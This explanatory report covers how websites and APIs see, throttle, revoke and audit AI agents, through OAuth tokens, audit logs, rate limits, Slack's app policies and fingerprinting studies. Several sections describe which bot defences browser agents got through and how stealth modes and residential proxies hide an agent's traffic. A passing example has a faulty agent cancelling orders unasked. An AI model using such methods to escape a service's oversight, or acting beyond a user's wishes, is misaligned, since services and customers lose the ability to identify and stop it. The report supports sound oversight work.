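# How services see, limit and cut off AI agents that use their screens or their APIs

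## What does a service see when an agent uses its API, and when it uses its screens?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal somebody has given it. Many of those steps take place on other companies' systems. For example, an agent might book a table through a restaurant site, update a record in an accounting package or cancel an order with a shop. In these examples, the restaurant site, the accounting package and the shop are the services. The operator is the company or person running the agent software, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. The user is the person the agent works for.

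An agent can use a service through its application programming interface (API) or through the screens made for people. Many online services offer an API, which is a set of addresses where other programs can send requests and get answers in fixed formats. To use the screens, the agent loads a page in a browser, reads its text or a screenshot of it, then clicks, types and scrolls. The user may not know which route the agent took. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the software decides whether to use a connected app, a browser or both for a given request.

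When an agent uses an API, the service learns about a request largely from the credential sent with it. An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a developer, whose program sends it with every request. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, the key identifies the calling project (the application or site), while an authentication token identifies the person using that project. An API key doesn't expire, so a thief can keep using it until the owner revokes it. It also gives no access to private data, and Google's *Credentials, access, security, and identity* recommends keys for things like public calendars and maps. To reach anything in a customer's account, a program needs an access token, which the service issues to one application, usually after the user logs in and agrees on a consent page. The token expires after a set time and allows only certain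 actions.

Web page requests are independent of one another, so a site that wants to remember a login stores a small string, called a session cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request. The period of logged-in access it represents is called a session. The site treats any browser that presents the cookie as the customer.

The service records each request as a line in its server log. A typical line holds the time, the internet (IP) address the request came from, the page or function requested, a code for success or failure, and the user-agent string, in which a browser gives its name and version. (The term predates AI agents and is unrelated to them.) Scripts on the page can collect more. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built test websites and visited them by hand and with agents, recording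 network traffic, server logs and browser traits such as screen size. Because a single log line holds little information, they had to match IP address, user-agent string and session cookie within a two-minute window to reconstruct each visit.

### One cancelled order, three log entries

Suppose a customer with account number 70418 orders a lamp from an online shop, then asks an agent to cancel the order, number 55102. The entries below are made up, as are the shop, the customer and the agents, but real services record fields like these.

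*Illustrative entry: an API call with the agent's own access token*

```
time         14:02:11
request      POST /v1/orders/55102/cancel
result       200 (success)
user         70418
application  ParcelHelper (ParcelHelper Ltd)
permissions  read orders, cancel orders
token        ending 9f3c, expires 15:00
run          r-20881
```

The shop can see from this that an application called ParcelHelper cancelled the order on behalf of customer 70418, using a permission that covers only orders. The user and the application appear in separate fields because the shop issued the token to that application for that user. The company name is weaker evidence because it is whatever the developer entered when registering. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to outside tools, supports open registration. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the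 OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that this lets anyone obtain a client credential without any link to a real developer.

The run number appears only if the operator sends one and the shop keeps it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample audit record for servers that take tasks from other agents. The record includes a similar identifier for the overall workflow, along with the calling agent's verified identity, its permissions and the outcome.

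*Illustrative entry: a local browser agent in the user's session*

```
time         14:02:11
request      POST /account/orders/55102/cancel
result       302 (on to "Order cancelled")
session      s-71be (customer 70418, logged in since Monday)
address      203.0.113.24 (home broadband)
user-agent   Chrome 144 on Windows
```

When an agent works in the customer's own browser, the shop's log shows that customer 70418 cancelled her order from home, in Chrome. The log line would be the same if she had clicked the button herself. Products that work this way are on general sale. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes Claude in Chrome as acting in the user's own Chrome, with the accounts already signed in, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes the same arrangement for ChatGPT users.

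*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that many browsing agents run on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and so send an ordinary user-agent string. Agents on a user's machine also send their traffic from a home connection. A service therefore can't use those two signals to tell such an agent from a person. Earlier lines in the log would show the customer's order list being opened and then the order, steps that a single API call would skip, but they wouldn't show who clicked. Scripts that measure typing and scrolling may distinguish agents from people better than logs do.

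*Illustrative entry: a cloud browser agent*

```
time         14:02:11
request      POST /account/orders/55102/cancel
result       302 (on to "Order cancelled")
session      s-c204 (customer 70418, logged in 13:58)
address      198.51.100.77 (data centre)
user-agent   Chrome 144 on macOS
platform     Linux
signed by    CloudHelper (signature valid)
```

A cloud browser runs on the operator's computers. OpenAI says its cloud browser has separate cookies and sessions, so a customer must log in there even if she is already logged in at home, and that login lasts for later tasks until it expires. The shop then has two live sessions for one customer. The entry for the cloud session shows the same account number, a four-minute-old login from a data centre, a browser that reports its operating system as macOS in one field and Linux in another, and the name of a company.

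The mismatch and the signature are both modelled on a real case. In August 2025 the software developer Willison sent ChatGPT's new browsing agent to a page on his own site and recorded its request (*ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, 2025). The user-agent string was that of Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. A third header named chatgpt.com as the sender, and a cryptographic signature let him check that claim. The signature covered the site's name, the type of request, the path and the header naming chatgpt.com, and was valid for an hour. None of its fields identified the user, the task or the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that the current cloud browser signs its requests with the same method.

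Some products sit between the two kinds of browser agent. Anthropic's desktop app has its own browser, separate from the user's, into which the user can import cookies from Chrome or Firefox. A shop would then presumably see the user's existing session coming from a second browser on the same home connection. OpenAI's desktop app also has a built-in browser with its own state, but *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing session.

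### Which user, operator, application, run and model

Attribution means linking an action to whoever or whatever caused it. A service may want to make that link at five levels, and the three entries differ in which levels they supply.

| | API call with the agent's own token | Local browser agent | Cloud browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, from the token | Yes, from the session | Yes, from a separate session |
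| Operator | Yes, as far as registration is reliable | No | Often, from a signature or address |
| Application | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Agent run | If the operator sends it | No | No |
| Model | If the operator sends it | No | No |

The service can easily identify the user, because an order belongs to an account. The account shows whose authority the request used, but not whether that person chose this action. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing systems made of several agents, states, "An agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user".

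One operator can run several applications. OpenAI operates both the cloud browser and the extension that works in a user's own Chrome, and a shop might welcome one and object to the other. Public labels are also sometimes out of date. OpenAI tells site owners that Akamai and HUMAN, two companies that filter web traffic, list the cloud browser as ChatGPT Agent, the name of an older product, and that the matching rule at Cloudflare, a third such company, uses a still older name, ChatGPT Operator. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as operator and marks the access as "intermediary", its word for bots that end users can control. So the operator's name doesn't show who wanted the order cancelled. When someone runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on a laptop, though, the user and operator are the same person.

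An agent run is one execution, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws a related distinction between an agent's configuration and a running process, since one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. A run number is useful to the shop mainly in a dispute, because the customer's instruction, the agent's plan and the pages it read are all in the operator's records, which the shop cannot see. If the shop and the operator share the number, the operator can find the right record. A session does not identify a run as well, because one login can serve many tasks.

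The model is the trained system making the choices, and the same product may use several. A service might want to know which one an agent is using if one version turned out to misread cancellation pages. South describes a form of identity token with fields for the agent's model, provider and version. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a version number predicts an agent's behavior less well than it predicts ordinary software's.

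### Seeing, throttling, revoking and holding to account

To supervise agents, a service needs four powers. Seeing is identifying which user, operator, application, run or model is behind a request when it arrives. Throttling is slowing or capping traffic, usually with a rate limit, which is the maximum number of requests one client may make in a given time. Revoking is withdrawing a credential or ending a session. Holding to account is tying an action afterwards to a person or company that must answer for it, with records good enough to use if that party denies it.

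A service can only limit or cut off what it can tell apart. Google Cloud's *Choosing an Authentication Method* explains that an API key lets the gateway identify the calling project and apply that project's quota. Suppose ParcelHelper develops a fault and starts cancelling orders without being asked. The shop can limit ParcelHelper across all its customers, or withdraw its tokens, and customer 70418 can still log in and place orders. If a local browser agent has the same fault, the shop can act only on a session, an account and a home IP address, all of which belong to the customer. Limiting any of them also slows her down, and ending the session logs her out along with the agent. With the cloud browser, the shop could end session s-c204 and leave s-71be alone, if it had noticed that they were different.

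For oversight, the most important difference is therefore whether the agent has its own token or borrows the user's session. A token lets the service identify the agent's application and limit it separately, while a borrowed session identifies only the customer. South calls it "nearly impossible" to tell a screen-using agent's actions from the user's own. That holds for the log lines above, but it is too strong for sites that also run measuring scripts, given what Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have since found on their test sites.

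An API call doesn't always show the service that an agent made it, though. Some services issue API keys or long-lived tokens to individual account holders, and a user can paste one into an agent. The agent's requests then carry the customer's own credential, and the service's record names only her and no application. South reports that services often log an agent's API calls without distinguishing them from the user's own actions, and calls the result a "black hole for accountability". Companies have a similar problem when their agents share API keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. These figures are second-hand and describe companies' internal practice more than consumer services. A shared key also makes several agents look like one program, so a limit meant for one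 of them applies to all.

A cloud browser works through screens but may still reveal its operator, though how often it does varies a good deal. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT's agent always came from a single network, and 88% of its addresses were marked as belonging to hosting companies. Two other cloud agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, came from 35 and 34 networks, and only 1 or 2% of their addresses had that mark, because both sent traffic through residential proxies, relays that make a request appear to come from a household. In BrowserUse's "stealth" mode, however, traffic came almost entirely from data centres. A shop can easily identify an operator that signs its requests and uses its own addresses. If the operator does neither, its visit can look much like the customer's own in the shop's logs.

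## How does an API let a service name, limit and audit an agent?

In the made-up log entry for ParcelHelper, the shop could list the customer, the application and its permissions in separate fields because a procedure before the agent's first call had established all three. Many services use OAuth for this, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines the current version, and *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) proposes a replacement. An older draft of OAuth 2.1 (Internet Engineering Task Force, 2021) gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner logs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The printing service then receives a token for the photos and never sees her password.

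### Registration, consent and the token

First, the developer of ParcelHelper registers the application with the shop, giving a name and the web address where the shop should send customers back after they approve. The shop returns a client identifier, which works like a username for the application, and usually a client secret, which works like its password.

When customer 70418 connects ParcelHelper to her account, her browser goes to a page on the shop's site. The request includes ParcelHelper's client identifier and the permissions it requests, which OAuth calls scopes. She logs in, reads that ParcelHelper would be able to see and cancel her orders, and agrees. The shop sends her browser back to ParcelHelper's address with a one-time code. ParcelHelper's server then sends the code and the client secret directly to the shop, which replies with an access token.

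The code protects the token. It passes through the browser's address bar, where it can leak, but a thief who copies it can't exchange it for the token without the secret. A laptop's owner can extract any secret stored in an installed program, so desktop programs often use a method called PKCE. The program generates a random value for each login, sends a scrambled version of it at the start and sends the value itself when it collects the token. Slack, the workplace messaging service, uses client secrets for AI agents that connect to it and also supports PKCE for desktop programs.

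At the end of the procedure, the shop holds a record like this one.

*Illustrative entry: what the shop stores for one access token*

```
token     ending 9f3c
client    c-3391 (ParcelHelper)
user      70418
scopes    read orders, cancel orders
issued    14:00
expires   15:00
```

The agent sends the token with every request. The shop looks up the token's client, user and scopes, and compares the scopes with what the agent is trying to do. If ParcelHelper tries to change the delivery address, the shop refuses, because the customer never approved that. Slack's *conversations.history method*, which documents the call for reading a channel's messages, lists separate error codes for a missing scope, an expired token, a revoked token and too many requests, so an agent's developer can find out why a call failed.

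Some scopes are much narrower than others. Slack has separate scopes for reading public channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages, so a company can keep an agent out of private conversations. But one scope covers both sending and scheduling messages, regardless of their content. A scope limits the kind of action, so a "cancel orders" scope would not stop ParcelHelper from cancelling the wrong order.

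An agent's access also depends on the kind of token it has. In Slack, an agent with a bot token can read only the conversations the bot has joined, while an agent with a user token can read every public channel and all the private conversations its user belongs to. OAuth also lets an application get access on its own behalf rather than a user's, and the service's record then identifies only the application.

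### How much a client identifier proves

How far a service can trust a client identifier depends on how the client was registered. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three kinds of registration, and its *Client Registration* ranks them in order of preference. The best option is to use details that the developer and the service have already agreed on. If there are none, the client can use a metadata document, a small file that its developer publishes on a website. The fallback is dynamic registration, the open registration that South warned about, in which the client submits its own details and automatically receives an identifier.

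When a client uses a metadata document, the file's web address is the client identifier. The proposal that introduced this method, Model Context Protocol's *Enable URL-based Client Registration*, requires the file to contain at least that address and a readable name for the consent page. Although anyone can write "ParcelHelper" in the name field, only someone who controls ParcelHelper's website can publish the file there. The service can therefore tell which website is behind the client, but not whether the website's owner is honest.

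Slack is stricter and doesn't accept dynamic registration. Every agent that connects to its MCP server must use a registered Slack app with a fixed identifier. Slack says it requires this for logging, rate limits and access control, and it lets a customer's administrators approve or reject each app. This is clearly better for oversight than open registration, but it lets Slack decide which apps may connect.

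### What two audit logs record

An audit log is a record of actions that administrators can search later, for example after a theft or a dispute. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, publishes the field lists for its logs. The table compares an event from GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, which covers a company's account, with two from its *Security log events*, which covers an individual user's account. Those two are a change of payment plan and the deletion of a cache, a set of stored files that GitHub's automation tool reuses.

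| | Organisation's log: plan change | User's log: plan change | User's log: cache deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account that acted | `actor`, `actor_id` | `actor`, `actor_id` | `actor`, `actor_id` |
| Type of credential | `programmatic_access_type` | `programmatic_access_type` | `programmatic_access_type` |
| Which token | `hashed_token`, `token_id` | No field | No field |
| What the token allowed | `token_scopes` | No field | `token_scopes` |
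| OAuth application | No field | No field | `oauth_application_id` |
| Client's description of itself | `user_agent` | `user_agent` | `user_agent` |
| Individual request | `request_id` | `request_id` | `request_id` |
| Model or agent run | No field | No field | No field |

If an agent moves a company to a more expensive plan, an administrator can use the organisation's log to find the token involved and everything it had permission to do. A user's own log shows only the type of credential the program used. Neither log's entry for the plan change has a field for the application that made it, although the entry for the cache deletion does.

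The `hashed_token` field in GitHub's audit log holds a hash of the token, a scrambled version that readers of the log can't turn back into the original. The same token always produces the same hash. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, an administrator who learns that a token has been stolen can search for all the events associated with it. GitHub records these credential details for actions outside its web interface, so the administrator has no token to search for if an agent acts through a browser.

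### Sixty calls at once, then one a second

A common way to set a rate limit is the token bucket. The service gives each client an imaginary bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens, which are counters and unrelated to access tokens. Each call uses one token, and the service adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If a call arrives when the bucket is empty, the service refuses it with status code 429, which means "too many requests".

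Suppose the shop gives ParcelHelper a bucket of 60 tokens and adds one token a second. If a faulty agent sends 200 calls at once when the bucket is full, the first 60 pass and the shop refuses the other 140. If the agent then retries one call a second, the 61st call passes after 1 second and the 200th after 140 seconds. In general, if N calls arrive together at a full bucket of size B that refills at r tokens a second, the last one passes after (N − B)/r seconds.

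If an impatient agent resends every outstanding call each second, one call still passes each second, so it finishes at 140 seconds, no sooner than the patient agent. But it sends 10,070 requests in total, compared with 340 for the patient agent, which makes an agent that ignores the limit easy to spot.

A large bucket lets an agent do a short burst of work, such as loading a customer's order history, without waiting. The refill rate limits how much it can do over a whole day. If the bucket holds 60 calls and refills at 60 calls a minute, an agent that starts with a full bucket can make up to 120 calls in the first minute, twice the long-run rate.

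According to Slack's *Rate limits*, most API functions fall into one of four tiers, which allow at least 1, 20, 50 or 100 requests a minute. Slack tolerates short bursts above these rates but keeps the burst limits private so that developers don't build to them. It also doesn't publish its exact method for limiting requests. When an app exceeds its limit, Slack returns an HTTP 429 error with the number of seconds to wait.

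Slack counts requests separately for each function, each app and each customer's workspace. An app that exceeds its limit for reading channels in one workspace can still post messages there and read channels in another. But the limit covers all the tokens that the app holds in a workspace, so if one employee's agent gets stuck in a loop, colleagues who use the same app may have to wait. A service could avoid this by counting requests separately for each user of an app, but an app with many users could then send far more traffic.

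### When the API does not identify the agent

Strictly, an API identifies a credential rather than an agent, so agents that share a key also share its limit. Suppose ten of an operator's agents share the shop's bucket of 60 and one of them sends the 200 calls. For the next 140 seconds, the other nine compete with it for one call a second.

GitHub users can create personal access tokens for their own scripts and also give them to an agent. GitHub records that an action used a personal access token, so an administrator can tell it apart from a click on the website. But an agent and a backup script that use the same token produce the same token hash. The `user_agent` field might help, but whoever writes the program chooses its contents. If a user created a separate token for each agent, the hashes would differ, but only that user would know which token belonged to which agent.

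Some companies also route their agents through a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's AI systems to models and tools. According to *Slack MCP server*, from the gateway maker LiteLLM, the company creates one Slack app and gives the app's credentials to the gateway, and each call then runs as the employee who signed in. Slack can see the employee and the app. If the company has a sales agent and a support agent behind the same gateway, Slack would presumably see the same app for both, and only the gateway's records could show which agent made a call.

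Even when an agent has its own client identifier, the identifier refers to the software product. The operator can switch models without changing the identifier, and many runs of the agent can share it. Credentials that name both the user and the agent, discussed later, would partly solve this problem. Without them, a service can trace a call to a registered application, and to a user if one gave consent, but not to a particular agent.

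### Slack's limits for apps outside its marketplace

A service that can tell applications apart can also treat them differently for business reasons. On 29 May 2025, Slack changed its terms and lowered the limits on two API functions, one for reading a channel's messages and one for reading a thread's replies. The change applied to apps that companies sell to Slack customers without a listing in the Slack Marketplace, Slack's app directory. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), such an app may make one request a minute and receive at most 15 messages per request. Apps that a customer builds for its own use may still make 50 or more requests a minute and receive up to 1,000 messages per request.

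An internal app can copy a channel of 30,000 messages in 30 requests, within a minute, while an unlisted commercial app needs 2,000 requests, which take more than 33 hours.

Slack first planned to apply the cut to existing installations of unlisted apps on 2 September 2025. An older version of its *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) shows that it postponed this to 3 March 2026. The current notice and the reference page for the channel function now exempt those installations, so the cut affects new unlisted apps and new customers of existing ones.

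In early 2026, Slack released an MCP server and a Real-Time Search API for AI agents (Slack, 2026), but only Marketplace apps and internal apps may use the MCP server. Since July 2026, Slack has also required an app to have at least 10 installations on active workspaces before it can apply to the Marketplace (Slack, 2026). A start-up whose app reads channel history must therefore get its first 10 installations while limited to one request a minute.

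Slack's stated reason is security. It warns in its notice that unvetted apps could use the two functions to "exfiltrate large amounts of sensitive conversational data". Slack reviews the security of Marketplace apps, checks whether they need the scopes they request and charges nothing for a listing. It also argues that bulk copies weaken its access controls, because someone outside a private channel might find that channel's messages in a copy held elsewhere. An app can use the Real-Time Search API to query messages when needed without storing them.

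The change disrupted companies whose products relied on stored copies. Glean sells a search tool that indexes a company's documents and messages across many services. It told customers that they could no longer add Slack data to its index, "hampering your ability to use your data" with the AI platform of their choice (Christy, 2025, *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data, The Information reports*). Dust, which makes AI agents for workplaces, temporarily stopped importing Slack messages for new customers and split its app in two to meet the new requirements.

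Critics think Salesforce was protecting its own AI products. Morgan, in *Salesforce Rivals Blocked From Using Slack Data*, called the change a competitive move that helps Agentforce, Salesforce's line of AI agents. Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026) points out that Slack's own AI could already read the same messages, and quotes AI consultant Wyatt Mayham as saying Salesforce was "pulling up the ladder". In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an agent that sits in Slack channels, reads their history and builds up a memory. That access is hard to reconcile with a worry about outsiders keeping copies, though administrators control part of what Claude Tag can reach.

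Slack's terms may be narrower than some accounts suggest. A National Law Review summary describes a ban on using Slack data in large language models, but Tech Trenches quotes the clause as a ban on using the data to *train* them, which would explain how Slack could later invite AI agents in. The National Law Review summary also reports that the terms prohibit bulk exports and long-term copies, which many customers had relied on.

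Slack lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies building on the new access route, so a wish to exclude rivals doesn't explain everything either. Constantin (2026), in *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*, reported that some employees worried when Claude Tag launched that it competed with Agentforce. Rob Seaman, who runs Slack, told the trade publication Salesforce Ben that he wanted Slack to be a hub for AI from Salesforce or its partners. A hub can make money from competitors that connect through it. Salesforce has taken a similar approach with its main product. Morgan (2025), in *Fivetran vs. Salesforce Dispute*, relays a report that the data company Fivetran was told to connect through Salesforce's marketplace or risk losing access.

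The security argument is strongest for the limit on new, unreviewed apps, because a fast reading function is a good way to steal a company's conversations. It is weaker for the exemption of apps that were already installed. An unlisted app that a customer installed in April 2025 has had no more review than one installed in June, yet it can still read messages at the old speed. Slack may have wanted to avoid breaking tools that customers depended on, but then the limits protect those customers less than Slack implied in its notice. The exemption for internal apps is easier to defend, because the company that builds the app also owns the messages.

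A service can also misclassify apps by accident. On 26 September 2025, Slack began refusing calls from customers' internal apps, which were supposed to be exempt. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) traces the fault to a change that mixed up app types. Slack took about three hours to fix it, and in that time some customers' internal tools couldn't read those customers' messages.

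## Can a website tell an agent from the person whose session it uses?

An agent that clicks through web pages has no client identifier for the service to look up. If the shop wants to know whether customer 70418 or her agent pressed "Cancel order", it has to infer this from traces the visit leaves. In tests published in 2026, researchers distinguished agents from people almost without error, but they used their own websites and agents they had recorded beforehand. Telling them apart is harder for a shop that has many visitors and a changing mix of agents.

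### What a website can observe at each layer

A fingerprint is a set of traits a service uses to recognise a kind of client. A website can collect those traits at five layers.

The IP address comes first. It shows which network the visitor is on, and commercial databases list which networks belong to hosting companies.

The browser and the site then agree how to encrypt the connection, a step called the TLS handshake. The browser's opening message lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Chrome, Firefox and a simple download script each send a different list, so the site can tell roughly what software is connecting even if the user-agent string is false.

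Each request also carries HTTP headers, short labelled lines that include the user-agent string, the visitor's preferred languages and whether the browser wants a page, an image or something else. A combination of headers that no ordinary browser sends suggests automation.

After the page loads, a script on it can read properties of the browser and the computer, such as the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. It can also record the timing of key presses, how the page scrolls and the path of the mouse pointer.

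| Layer | What the service observes | Agent in the user's own browser | Cloud browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Network and rough location | Same as the user | Operator's network, or a relay |
| TLS handshake | Encryption options | Same as the user | Operator's browser software |
| HTTP headers | Browser version, languages, type of request | Largely the same | Operator's browser software |
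| Browser properties | Screen, fonts, time zone, processor | Largely the same | Operator's computer |
| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling, mouse movement | Different in the 2026 tests | Different in the 2026 tests |

A local browser agent differs from its user mainly in behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues recorded three handshake fingerprints for Claude for Chrome, and all three also appeared when a person used the same version of Chrome. By contrast, ChatGPT's cloud agent had a single fingerprint, which no other tool in their tests shared.

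Browser properties can also fail to distinguish one local agent from another. On a Mac, Wang and colleagues got the same browser fingerprint from Claude for Chrome, the open-source agent Browser Use and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Perplexity's Comet, another browser with a built-in agent, had a different fingerprint.

### How much each layer reveals

Three research groups measured how well these layers identify an agent. Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site, with about 1,000 visits per agent. They asked 56 students to do the same tasks on their own computers. Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 visits to test sites with a short form. The visitors were six agents, some older automation tools and the researchers themselves, who used two Linux machines. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues ran each of six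 agents through seven pages 30 times and compared them with 30 volunteers and three conventional crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically).

Each group trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide whether a visit came from a person or an agent, and which agent. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. For Comet, for example, precision is the share of visits labelled "Comet" that came from Comet, and recall is the share of Comet's visits that got the label. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives each group's average F1 over all the agents and other visitors.

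| Evidence used | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Not tested alone | 0.54 | Not tested alone |
| TLS handshake | Not tested | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| HTTP headers | Not tested | Counted with browser properties | 0.79 |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | Not tested | 0.85 |
| Browser properties | 0.82 | 0.93 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | Not tested | 1.00 |
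| All layers tested | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the agents and tasks differ. But both groups that measured behaviour found it the best single source of evidence, and it is also the layer that a local agent doesn't share with its user.

The network layers worked well only for cloud agents. Using the IP address and the handshake together, Fayolle and colleagues' classifier identified every cloud agent but kept confusing the local tools with one another. Kang and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical handshakes and headers, and their classifier never identified Gemini from either. They suggest that the three agents may share infrastructure, but another possible explanation is that the researchers ran all three in the same kind of browser. Every request from these agents carried a label for a Chrome browser running without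 a visible window. An agent working in a user's open browser window would presumably not have that label, so a shop can learn little from the header results about agents in its customers' own sessions.

The 0.82 for browser properties may understate how well a shop could separate agents from people, because most of the mistakes Wang and colleagues describe were mix-ups between agents with the same fingerprint. But the figure may also be too high, because no student shared a fingerprint with an agent. The students used their own computers, while the local agents ran on the researchers' machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could well share fingerprints in practice, and this is almost certain when an agent runs in its user's own browser.

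The 0.93 from Fayolle and colleagues is more encouraging, because the classifier told people and local agents apart even though they used the same two machines. But each tool ran in nearly the same configuration on every visit. A fixed window size might be enough to identify an agent in that experiment, but it would be far less useful among thousands of customers whose windows vary.

### Typing, scrolling and pointing

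The students typed slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Several agents pasted text or filled a whole field in one step, and those that pressed keys did so much faster and more regularly than people. Agents also scrolled in jumps. With all seven agents, the mouse pointer appeared at the next target without moving there, whereas a student's pointer travelled there along a curve.

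These traits are not fixed. Kang and colleagues report that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the pointer from one click to the next and typed letter by letter, whereas ChatGPT's agents pasted their text in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The two groups tested different OpenAI products, but a shop with a simple rule such as "no pointer movement means an agent" would catch one and miss the other. Kang and colleagues could still separate all six agents because they used many other traits. For example, only two of the six clicked a button that appeared when the pointer was over a panel, and four skipped the last page.

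These differences depend on the page. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the behaviour in two of their tasks and tested it on the third. F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on the shop and 0.63 on the flight booking. Adding browser properties raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Those scores are probably too high, because the agents ran on the same machines in training and testing, and the classifier could partly recognise the machines. A shop could avoid the drop in F1 by training the classifier on agents recorded on its own pages, but it would have to record them again after a redesign.

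A website also needs time to observe behaviour. When Wang and colleagues gave their classifier only the start of each visit, its performance levelled off after about three minutes if it used behaviour alone, and after about one minute if it also used browser properties. Most agents finished a task within three minutes. Kang and colleagues reached an F1 of just over 0.6 after three page requests, when most of the evidence still came from handshakes and headers. A shop that wants to stop an unwanted cancellation as it happens therefore has weaker evidence than one that investigates it the next day.

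### Which defences stopped agents

Most websites use a ready-made defence instead of training their own classifiers. Fayolle and colleagues put several common defences in front of their test sites and tried 16 combinations of agent, language model and operating mode. This table shows how many of the 16 each defence stopped, including visits that timed out.

| Defence | How it works | Stopped, of 16 |
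|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks automated visitors to stay out | 0 |
| User-agent filter | Refuses clients with listed names | 0 |
| Anubis | Makes the browser do a calculation | 0 |
| Turnstile | Checks the browser in the background | 2 |
| Cloudflare's free bot settings | Challenge suspicious traffic and block listed AI crawlers | 3 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores the visitor in the background | 6 |
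| Prosopo | Asks the visitor to complete a test | 12 |
| robots.txt, filter, Prosopo and Anubis | Combined | 12 |
| robots.txt, filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's settings | Combined | 6 |

The only defence that stopped most agents was a visible test, which every human customer would also have to complete. Adding three other defences to it stopped no more agents. Modes meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to stop, because they introduced contradictions between layers. Only two agents got through every defence with at least one model, and both ran on the user's own machine.

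Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare separately, using its free plan with two controls switched on: AI Crawl Control, which blocks chosen AI crawlers and assistants, and Block AI Bots, which blocks AI crawlers in general. The only agent Cloudflare kept out was Manus, a cloud agent from Meta. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so Wang and colleagues think the block worked because Manus identifies itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from servers belonging to Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but their agents completed the tasks anyway.

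Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own classifier, which detected all seven agents. The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare, because they trained the classifier on those seven agents, while the two Cloudflare controls mainly target crawlers. They also didn't test Cloudflare's paid products. But the result does mean that a small site shouldn't assume that turning on the free AI settings keeps browser agents out.

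There is less evidence from live websites. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (*Beyond the Landing Page*, 2026) sent two browser agents to 2,000 popular sites between July and September 2026 and recorded how often a site refused a page with a "forbidden" or "too many requests" error. On the first page, sites refused the agents 5.3% to 8.1% of the time, about as often as they refused ordinary scripted browsers (6.0% to 8.1%). On later pages, the refusal rate for a standard scripted browser rose from 0.2% to 10.4% at sites where it loaded at least six pages, while the agents' rate did not rise.

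The researchers also asked 26 people to browse some of the same sites, and the sites refused people and agents at similar rates. On first pages that both groups visited, sites refused the people 3.0% of the time and the agents 3.5%. On later pages, they refused people at most 0.4% of the time and never refused the agents.

A site that lets an agent through may still have recognised it. Sakib and colleagues found signs of hidden bot checks on 17% to 24% of the agents' pages, compared with 9% to 12% of people's. The agents in the study all ran on a single open model and never logged in. Once a customer logs in, a shop can also compare her behaviour with her past habits, such as how she usually types, but it has more to lose if it refuses her.

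### One million sessions

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when agents are rare. Suppose the shop has a million sessions a month and 2% of them, or 20,000, are agents. A detector that catches 95% of agents flags 19,000 and misses 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 980,000 human sessions, that adds 4,900. About one in five of the 23,900 flagged sessions is then human.

In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are agents, *t* the share of agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, the proportion of flagged sessions that are human is

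(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same detector, the share of flagged sessions that belong to human users falls to about 5% if agents make up 10% of sessions and rises to 72% if they make up 0.2%. A small specialist shop that few agents visit would therefore mostly flag human customers.

This is why a high F1 in a laboratory doesn't transfer to a shop. Wang and colleagues collected about 7,000 agent visits and 546 human ones, so agents made up 93% of the traffic. In that mix, the detector from the example would flag 6,650 agents and about three people, so it would look almost flawless.

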